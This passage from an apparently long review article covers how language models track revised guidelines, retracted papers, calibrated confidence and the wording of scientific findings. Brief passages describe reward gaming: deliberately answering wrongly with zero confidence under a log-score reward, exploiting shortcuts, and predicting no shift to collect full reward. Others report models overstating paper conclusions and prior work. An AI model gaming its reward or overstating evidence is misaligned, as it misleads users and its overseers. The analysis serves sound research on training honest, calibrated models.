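1. They show Qwen3-4B a current recommendation and ask whether it is correct.
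2. If the model rejects the recommendation, they ask what it would advise instead and how the two differ.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro turns the recommendation, the model's alternative and the contrast between them into a training question about an invented patient.

The questions come in four formats. Three of them (short answer, fill in the blank and multiple selection) deal with one patient at a time. In the fourth, *extended matching*, the model has to match each of several similar patients to the right answer from one shared list, which requires it to tell related recommendations apart.

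In the main test, the model had to work out the stage of a patient's cancer in 1,992 cases. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% after training with extended matching, and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the other formats. GPT-5.4, a far larger model without this training, scored 65.1%. Extended matching also slightly improved the model's score on a test of conversations with clinicians. Two methods that directly edit a model's stored facts cut that score by more than half.

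The "old" side of each contrast is Qwen3-4B's own answer, which may never have appeared in any guideline. Because all four formats include the contrasts, the experiment can compare ways of arranging them, but it can't show whether training on the contrasts works better than training on the new recommendations alone.

The cases closest to a true revision are those where returning to an earlier staging rule would change the patient's stage. They make up 2.5% of the test, or about 50 cases. Extended matching raised accuracy on them from 56% to 62%, a gain of three correct answers.

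Huang and colleagues also show how an old benchmark can make an updated model look worse. They used an earlier set of guideline questions in which only 43.8% of the lung cancer answers still agreed with current guidance. The original model scored 32.7% on these, and every retrained version scored lower. Retraining probably hadn't damaged the model's knowledge of lung cancer, because accuracy on the lung cases in the up-to-date staging test rose from 44.8% to 58.4% with extended matching.

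### Retracted papers

A journal *retracts* a paper when it withdraws it after publication, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models, without web access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. On tens of thousands of other papers, about 0.1% or less of the models' answers were false alarms.

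The instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have hidden some of what the models had learned. In many answers, they explained that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Still, all three models correctly flagged the same 14 papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had clearly learned of some retractions in training. The models often gave the wrong reasons for a retraction.

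Tools with web access could look up whether a paper has been retracted, but they don't do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether a journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, got all five right for none of them.

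In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked models which study had reached each paper's conclusion. The retracted paper was the right answer, so the useful measure is whether the model warned about the retraction. ChatGPT-4o used the retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognised it in 32. DeepSeek-v3 hardly ever found the paper and invented references in 82 answers.

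Users may get even fewer warnings when they don't ask about a paper's status. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and mentioned the problem in none of them. *Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI research systems as 1 minus the share of their supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites widely would score about 0.998 without checking for them. The score also treats all citations alike, so a report with 50 supporting citations gets 0.98 whether its one unflagged retracted source is incidental or the only evidence for its main conclusion.

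Another idea is to remove the claims from the model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used two sets of questions about the same 141 claims from retracted papers and trained models to forget the answers to one set. With one method, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on that set but only from 85% to 78% on the other, so the model had mostly unlearned the questions rather than the claims. With a different method, forgetting did carry over to the other set in Llama-3-8B, but the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 65% to 51%.

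### What a model would need to store

Deleting a claim would often be the wrong response to a retraction, because a retraction withdraws one study's support and doesn't establish the opposite. In the toy example from the first section, a claim with three studies for it and one against has a mean of 0.75. If journals retract two of the supporting studies, the mean falls to 0.5. If they retract two supporting studies for a claim with 98 for and 2 against, the mean stays at about 0.98. A model that has stored only the verdict "supported" can't distinguish these cases.

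To keep up with changing evidence, a model would need the verdict on each claim, the date when it held, and the studies behind it. For the antibiotics question, one entry would read "2006, too little evidence, eight studies" and the next "2019, probably a small benefit, 16 studies". Each entry would link to its studies and note their quality. A model could then answer questions about past advice, explain why the advice changed, and work out how much a new trial or a retraction should matter.

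These entries can be stored outside the model's weights. ProClaim, the agent described in the previous section, already keeps its list of facts outside the model's working text and links each fact to a paper. If every verdict were dated and regularly checked against a public database of retractions, a list like this could change with the evidence without retraining the model.

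## Training models to weigh evidence and report its strength

A model that stores dated verdicts still has to judge how much a new result should change them. Training on revised guidance teaches particular answers, and a more general approach is to train this judgement. The model states a probability, and developers reward it more the closer that probability is to what happened.

### Why the reward favours honest probabilities

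Let *θ* be 1 if a claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability the model states. A common reward for a single claim is 1 minus the Brier score, or 1 − (*p* − *θ*)².

Suppose the true chance that *θ* = 1 is *q*. The model then earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and 1 − *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. On average it loses *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which multiplies out to *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, so we can write the average reward as:

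1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The model's answer, *p*, affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and lowers the reward otherwise. The best policy is therefore to state the true chance, *q*. If *q* is 0.7, answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, answering 0.5 earns 0.75, and answering 1 earns 0.70.

Other plausible rewards lack this property. With 1 − |*p* − *θ*|, the average reward is (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1). When *q* is 0.7, this is highest at *p* = 1, so a model would learn to exaggerate its confidence. Statisticians call a score *proper* if stating the true chance gives the best average result. The logarithmic score, which is log *p* for a true claim and log(1 − *p*) for a false one, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A model that assigns a probability of 0.999 to a false claim loses 6.9 points under the logarithmic score, while the squared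 penalty never exceeds 1.

The reward also pays for knowledge, since a model that could tell which claims are true would earn 1 instead of 0.79.

### Rewarding confidence in answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer and does not penalize overconfidence.

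*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance *c* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states *c* as its confidence, and equals *c* − *c*(1 − *c*), or *c*². This rises with *c*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

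The logarithmic score doesn't work in this combination. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, averages −0.19. Whenever a model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence score. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

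| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. But calibration is easier than telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.235 that a model would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 0.62. On the other question sets, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) develops the approach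 by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, could use the logarithmic score safely because they separated answering from stating confidence. Llama-3-8B first answered a trivia question. The researchers then froze the answer and rewarded only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, so the model had nothing to gain from answering badly. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63%. On MedQA, medical exam questions the model had not trained on, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, calibration error barely changed, though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

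Both methods train a model to judge whether its own answer is right, which differs from judging the evidence for a claim. A model's confidence may reflect how often the claim appeared in its training data rather than how much evidence supports it. *EvidenceRL* (2026) ties answers more closely to evidence by rewarding medical answers that agree with material in the prompt. But the reward depends on faithfulness to that material, not on the material's strength, so a model could be rewarded for accurately repeating a poor study.

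### EDB-Bio: predicting the result of a hidden experiment

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied the squared reward to real experiments. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, in equal numbers from three sources:

- *Tahoe*: a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
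- *DepMap*: a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene in order to grow.
- *GWAS*: a genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait.

For each hypothesis, the researchers hid the result of the experiment that tests it directly. They then showed the model up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and asked it for the probability that the hidden result would support the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses in each source are supported.

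One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. A trained model was given seven results. In two, the same drug had raised the gene's activity in other cell lines, and the other five showed no clear effect. The model answered 0.20. In the hidden experiment, the drug raised the gene's activity, so the low answer was right.

A hypothesis is labeled "not supported" (*θ* = 0) if the hidden result contradicts it or is inconclusive. Inconclusive results account for about two thirds of the unsupported hypotheses in Tahoe and 85% of those in the other two sources. A low probability therefore means that one experiment probably won't clearly support the hypothesis, which could still be true.

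Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they call Ibis0. They trained two by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (*p* − *θ*)². One of these reasons in text before it answers, and the other answers immediately. For the third, a *classifier*, the researchers replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that outputs a single probability, and trained it directly on a logarithmic score. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 for comparison. The last column shows scores after the researchers used labelled examples from each source to rescale every model's probabilities, which leaves their order essentially unchanged.

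| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.73 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

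The two frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well but scored worse than a forecaster who always says 0.5. Their main fault was giving probabilities that were too low. This may be less of a failure than it looks, because only about 9% of measurements in Tahoe are significant and about 10% of the gene and cell pairs in DepMap are positive, so low probabilities would be sensible outside a benchmark that the researchers had balanced. On GWAS, a catalogue of published associations that contains mostly positive results, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202, compared with 0.338 on Tahoe and 0.292 on DepMap. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse.

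Rescaling removed most of the gap. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than the version of Ibis0 with reasoning and slightly worse than the version without it. Only the classifier kept a clear lead, possibly because its training avoided the randomness of sampled answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when developers know the right label for every example, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without that randomness.

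Some of the classifier's success didn't come from weighing evidence. On GWAS, where it had its best Brier score (0.154), it put an average probability of 0.73 on the correct label before it was given any results, and 16 results raised that by only 0.05. For 53% of the GWAS test hypotheses, the hidden result had also appeared in the training data as evidence for another hypothesis. Removing all such overlaps hardly changed the scores, so memorised results explain little of how well it did without evidence. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to variants that people tend to inherit together, which carry nearly the same information.

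On Tahoe, the classifier had a Brier score of 0.206. A simple statistical program given only the numbers, without the names of any drug, gene or cell line, scored 0.221. The program therefore achieved about two thirds of the classifier's improvement over always answering 0.5, without any knowledge of biology.

### Measuring each change of mind

Because EDB-Bio reveals evidence piece by piece, the researchers could also check how far each result moved a model. A change in probability is a poor measure of this. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 looks trivial, but it halves the chance of being wrong. Igoe and colleagues instead use the *weight of evidence*, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

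*w* = 10 log₁₀ (odds after ÷ odds before), where odds = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Weight of evidence is measured in decibans, a unit that I. J. Good and Alan Turing introduced for evidence that arrives in sequence. Raising a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which takes about 6 decibans. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 takes about 3 decibans, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.67. Keynes's weight is a different quantity, which grows with every relevant piece of evidence. Decibans can be negative, so two opposing results can cancel out.

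The researchers tested whether each model's updates were the right size by comparing them with how much more often the hypotheses then turned out to be supported. They summarised the result as a slope. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacted.

Every model overreacted. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. When it raised its estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, a rise to only about 0.55 would have matched the outcomes. After reinforcement learning, the slope rose to 0.89, and the matching estimate would have been 0.77. The frontier models fell in between. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41.

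The slope of 0.89 excludes results that didn't change the stated probability at all. These were 68% of the total for that version of Ibis0, so the slope describes only the remaining 32%. Measured slopes may be somewhat too low for models that write their probabilities in words, because their answers vary slightly each time and this noise pushes the slope down.

The order of the evidence should make no difference. To test whether it did, the researchers placed one strong supporting result at different points among nine neutral ones. Four of the seven models gave the strong result more weight when it came first. This bias was largest in the classifier, at 1.01 decibans, which is enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. It was 0.69 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning and 0.18 for the version of Ibis0 trained from that model. Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0 had a slight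 bias in the opposite direction, of 0.27 decibans, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear bias.

In another test, directly relevant to contested claims, the researchers paired a supporting result with an invented opposite result of the same size. When a consistent model sees both, its belief should shift by the sum of the shifts each result causes alone. Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by 7.5 decibans on average. Reinforcement learning cut the discrepancy to about 0.9, though the classifier's remained at 4.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had none of this training, was the most consistent, with a discrepancy of 0.26.

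### What carries over to a new field

The researchers then trained the classifier on two of the sources and tested it on the third. Splitting the Brier score into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error, as in the fourth section, shows what the classifier had learned.

| Source left out of training | Brier score | Share of calibration gain kept | Share of resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
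| Tahoe | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| DepMap | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| GWAS | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

The classifier stayed calibrated in new fields but could no longer tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In two of the three cases, it did no better than a forecaster who always says 0.5. Even the calibration may be partly an artefact. Half the hypotheses in each of the three sources are supported, so a classifier could look calibrated in a new field by still averaging about 0.5, without having learned anything about evidence. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and a test field with a different share of supported hypotheses would settle it.

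### Choosing the next experiment

A model with good probabilities should also be able to work out which experiment would teach it most. In this test, the model faced 16 experiments with hidden results and chose which to reveal. For each candidate, the researchers' method went through these steps:

1. A second trained model imagined one result that would support the hypothesis the candidate tests, and one that would not.
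2. The classifier calculated how uncertain it would be about the main hypothesis after each result.
3. It averaged the two, weighted by how likely each result was.
4. The method chose the experiment with the largest expected drop in uncertainty.

The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.062 bits for the best model that was simply asked to choose and 0.023 bits for random choice. Igoe and colleagues report the improvement over the best model as a 2.5-fold gain. Starting from a probability of 0.5, the three reductions would correspond to moving to about 0.73, 0.65 and 0.59. The gain depended on the explicit calculation, because Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the researchers just asked it to choose.

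The comparison also favours the new method because the researchers used the same classifier to choose the experiments and to measure how much uncertainty those experiments removed. The classifier overreacts, with a slope of 0.41, so the method may partly have chosen experiments that the classifier would overreact to. The method's advantage is smaller on a measure tied to the hidden answers. It reached a given level of belief in the truth with 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice, but did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5.

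### Why a probability is not enough

Training on this reward can't teach a model to distinguish the first section's emerging claim (1, 1) from its contested claim (50, 50), because the best answer for both is 0.5.

The model could instead state a whole distribution and be scored on that, but it's hard to find a score that works. Scoring only the distribution's mean treats the two claims alike. Averaging the squared error over the distribution gives (mean − *θ*)² plus the variance. That score always favours a narrower distribution, so a model would learn to describe emerging claims as if they had a hundred studies behind them. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude more generally, in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, that no score seems to reward honesty about a lack of knowledge in the way that proper scores reward honest probabilities.

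Some systems change the form of the answer instead. *InfoGatherer* (2026) uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can divide the belief from each source among "true", "false" and "either". Two sources that put 0.8 on opposite answers have a conflict of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while two that put everything on "either" have none. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) asks a model about the same hypothesis repeatedly and lets it reply "cannot comment", with frequent abstentions widening the resulting distribution. Both formats can express the difference between a contested claim and an emerging one, but neither rewards a model for reporting that difference accurately.

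One way to avoid the problem is to score two outcomes for the same claim. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers and gives it the first as input when it predicts the second. The first answer improves a calibrated model's prediction only if the model was missing information. Applied to studies, this method would distinguish the emerging claim from the contested one. After one supporting study, the correct probability that the next will also be supportive is 0.667 for the emerging claim and 0.505 for the contested one, and the ordinary squared reward penalises a model that confuses the two.

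| Kind of claim | Chance that the next study supports it | Average shift in that chance after one study | Chance that the next two studies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.167 | 66.7% |
| Contested (50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 50.5% |
| Settled as true (98, 2) | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 96.1% |
| Settled as false (2, 98) | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 96.1% |

### Four further training targets: an analysis

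Besides the probability that a claim is true, developers could train models to predict at least four things: the grade experts give the evidence, how far experts agree, the chance that the claim will be reversed, and how much the probability will shift after the next study. Comparing these targets requires analysis because the relevant experiments used different data and models, so their results can't be compared directly.

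**Expert grades** have the most data, including the IPCC and IARC labels, the GRADE ratings in Cochrane reviews and the largely automated grades in Tayebi Arasteh's collection of medical claims. A model could spread its probability over the possible grades and earn a squared-error reward for each. The fine-tuned climate classifier shows that this kind of training works to a degree even when the model has no studies to read, so a model could learn to predict grades without learning to weigh evidence.

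A model can use a claim's source, as well as its wording, as a shortcut to the grade. In Tayebi Arasteh's collection, only the US Preventive Services Task Force supplies claims at all four grades, so a model that recognises another source's style can rule out some grades. The grades are also strongly associated with whether the claims are true (0.61 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one), so a model could do well by judging truth without considering the evidence. To prevent these shortcuts, developers would need to rewrite all the claims in one style, balance true and false claims at every grade, and test the model on sources it had never seen.

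For expert agreement, *θ* could be whether a randomly chosen specialist endorses the claim. A survey collects many such outcomes for one claim, so it can show directly whether specialists are split. Large surveys of this kind are scarce. The closest substitutes are the IPCC's agreement ratings, the individual forecasts that SCORE collected about replication, and the counts of supporting and opposing findings for 51,292 claims about drugs and genes.

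A model could score well by reacting to phrases such as "some researchers argue", or by assuming that scientists disagree about every topic of public controversy. The second shortcut would lead it to label the question of whether vaccines cause autism as contested. Test sets should therefore include settled claims that the public disputes, as well as claims that specialists dispute but the public has never heard of. Agreement is also a poor measure of how much evidence exists, so the model would need a second target for the amount of evidence.

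To train a model to estimate **the chance of reversal within a set period**, a developer would choose a period, such as five years, and set *θ* to 1 if stronger evidence overturned the claim in that time. The reviews of medical journals provide 460 reversals, and replication projects provide several hundred related outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained automated forecasters on 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models imitate the participants in 14 studies, without training them for the task, to see whether the original effects appeared. Their best F1 score was 77%. Always predicting success would score 78% if success counts as the positive class, because nine of the 14 studies had replicated.

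Reversals of settled claims are rare, so a good score is easy to get. If 4% of claims fail, a model that always answers 0.04 has a Brier score of 0.038 without having read anything. A model could improve on that by noticing the field, the word "pilot" or a result that barely reached statistical significance. Some of these clues are legitimate, since small studies do fail more often, but using them doesn't replace appraising the study. A model may also have read about the reversal itself, because any claim with a five-year record is old enough to appear in training text. The model would also partly learn which claims attract new trials, since only those can be overturned.

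**The expected shift after the next study** comes closest to the definition of maturity. Existing meta-analyses could supply many examples. If a review pools ten trials with known dates, a developer can start with the earliest, add the others in date order, and record how far each one moves the result, which gives nine examples. Gartlehner and colleagues cut off bodies of evidence in a similar way to test evidence grades, and programs that predict changes in the conclusions of systematic reviews already use a related target.

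A model could use cautious language as a shortcut instead of weighing the evidence. Authors write "further research is needed" after strong and weak studies alike, but a model might still gain a little from the phrase, or from the year of the review. Giving the model a table of the earlier studies, with their sizes, designs and results, would remove most of those clues. The model would also need the size of the coming study, because a trial of 10,000 people can change a result that a trial of 50 can't.

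Developers must measure the shift in the pooled data, not in the model's own probability. Otherwise a model could earn the full reward by predicting no shift and then keeping its probability the same after the new study. The model would also have to report its probability alongside the shift, because the shift is near zero both for claims settled as true and for claims settled as false.

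## How models word findings for readers, and whose judgement they follow

A model could weigh the evidence for a claim correctly and still mislead people, because most readers see only a sentence, without a probability or a grade. Latour and Woolgar found that claims lose their qualifiers as scientists come to accept them, so readers can reasonably take an unqualified statement to mean that the matter is settled. If a model drops the qualifiers just to be brief, readers will draw the same conclusion.

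### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden a paper's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. Most were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers looked in each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

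- a *generic*, which makes a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", as in "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied
- a recommendation to act on the result

For example, one abstract concluded that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the conclusion.

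Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries of those abstracts that did.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
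| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common in every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of something and then think of it more. Another possible explanation is that the request produced longer summaries. A single broad sentence is enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised, and a longer summary may be more likely to contain one.

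The published comparisons look larger than the differences in the table because they are odds ratios. The odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high for Llama as for the abstracts, but the share of broad conclusions was about four and a half times as high. The odds were also nearly five times as high for the models' summaries of full articles as for summaries that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

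Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is weak support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the rate of broad conclusions and did only one point better than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise. ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts isn't significant either, because its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold they set to allow for multiple comparisons. One hundred abstracts are too few to tell these two models apart.

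The study measures whether a summary is faithful to its paper, not whether it is right about the evidence as a whole. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a fault even if forty other studies agree, and a summary that says a drug "may" help can still count as too broad. The generic present tense is correct for a settled claim, but a single new trial often supports only an emerging one, and these summaries use the generic present for that too.

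Some qualifiers are lost before a model summarises a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields one model judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, while assertive language stayed level. The timing alone doesn't prove that the models caused the drop. If they did, language models are now removing qualifiers both when they help write abstracts and when they summarise them.

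### How readers take a bare claim

*Generics in science communication* (2026), by a team that includes Peters and Chin-Yee, tested how readers interpret such wording. The researchers wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medical papers in three forms: a generic, a past-tense version, and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate, on five-point scales, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

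Biomedical researchers rated the conclusions as less widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.48 points, and psychologists did so by 0.32. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively. The gap between ChatGPT-5 and the specialists was wider on credibility, where ChatGPT-5 was 1.05 points above laypeople and both groups of specialists were about 0.2 below. So a researcher who writes a generic probably means something narrower than a lay reader understands, and a model asked to relay the claim may interpret it more broadly than either.

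The high ratings don't establish that the models are gullible, because the study did not grade the evidence for its 18 conclusions and so can't show whether the high ratings went to the well-supported ones. One conclusion was that statins reduce major cardiovascular events, which deserves a high rating. The models may also have recalled related research that the laypeople had never seen.

Across all the groups, the past tense lowered the perceived breadth of a claim by 0.36 points and hedging lowered it by 0.30. Hedging also lowered credibility slightly, by 0.14, while the past tense raised it by 0.05. When the researchers asked how best to report a single significant finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often giving clarity for non-experts as the reason. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched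 the human ones.

Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, compare the headline "Exercise helps teens quit smoking" with "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking". Readers rate generic claims like the first as more important and more widely applicable than versions with "some". Haigh, Birch and Pollet point out in *Does ‘Scientists believe…’ imply ‘All scientists believe...’?* that a headline beginning "Scientists believe" leaves readers to guess whether it means all scientists or a few.

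In *The Language of Doubt Impacts Consensus Judgements*, Hew, Rottman and Horne (2025) showed participants factual or moral claims along with the percentage of the public that agreed with each one. Some participants judged whether there was a consensus, and others judged whether there was a lack of consensus. Judgements of consensus depended on both the percentage and participants' prior beliefs, while judgements of a lack of consensus hardly depended on prior beliefs. The framing mattered even though everyone saw a percentage, which suggests that a model can't undo the effect of saying consensus is lacking just by adding a number. The percentages described public opinion, however, so applying the result to agreement among scientists is an extrapolation.

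### One finding in four versions

An invented finding about evening light therapy and sleep in older adults illustrates what a model's wording has to convey. The claim stays the same, and only the evidence behind it changes.

| Maturity | Wording |
|---|---|
| Settled as true | Evening light therapy improves sleep in older adults. Forty trials with 9,000 people agree, and one more is unlikely to change that. |
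| Settled as false | Evening light therapy does not improve sleep in older adults. Forty trials with 9,000 people found no useful difference. |
| Contested | Trials disagree about whether evening light therapy improves sleep in older adults. About half of the forty found a benefit, possibly because they used brighter lamps. |
| Emerging | In one trial, 60 older adults slept better after evening light therapy. Nobody has repeated it, so the next trial could change the answer. |

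Readers need to know that plenty of evidence exists on a contested claim and what the disagreement is about, and how little evidence there is for an emerging one. "Evening light therapy might improve sleep" conveys neither, since it fits both cases equally well. One participant in *Generics in science communication* complained that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

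Most of the information about maturity is in the second sentence of each version, which a short summary will cut. If there's only room for one sentence, the verb phrase has to show how settled the claim is: "improves", "does not improve", "trials disagree about whether", "one small trial found".

### False balance and false certainty

*False balance* means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often starts with journalists' decent habit of giving both sides, which they then apply to facts as well as opinions. An example would be answering that "experts are divided" on whether vaccines cause autism. *False certainty* is the opposite error, presenting an open question as settled, as in the summary of the dulaglutide trial.

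A model has to hedge according to the evidence for each claim. If a developer trains it to hedge more on every claim, it will describe new findings better and settled ones worse. Training it to hedge less has the reverse effect.

How much a model hedges also shouldn't depend on the user. Cheon tested whether sceptical users could push three small open models into false balance on settled science, and found no general retreat from the consensus. On climate, Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker under the same pressure. In longer climate conversations, its corrections of myths became firmer, but its statements of basic facts became less firm.

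Cheon treats the rise in assertion as a kind of robustness. It's better than giving in to the doubter, but somebody's doubt doesn't add to the evidence for climate change. A model that responded the same way on a contested claim would express false certainty to a reasonable sceptic.

Models can also make an open question sound partly answered by overstating earlier work. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a language modelling conference, all published after the models' training. Six systems searched for earlier papers, with the paper that answered the question excluded, and replied to a researcher who asked whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, each system saw the papers it had found and gave a yes-or-no judgement.

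| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |

Part of this gap comes from the format. A yes-or-no question forces a choice, whereas an ordinary answer can say "partly", which is sometimes right. But the ordinary answers also contained errors. Of their 43 claims that an earlier paper had answered the question or come close, a separate check found 34 wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check those papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could detect shortfalls that their ordinary answers didn't reflect.

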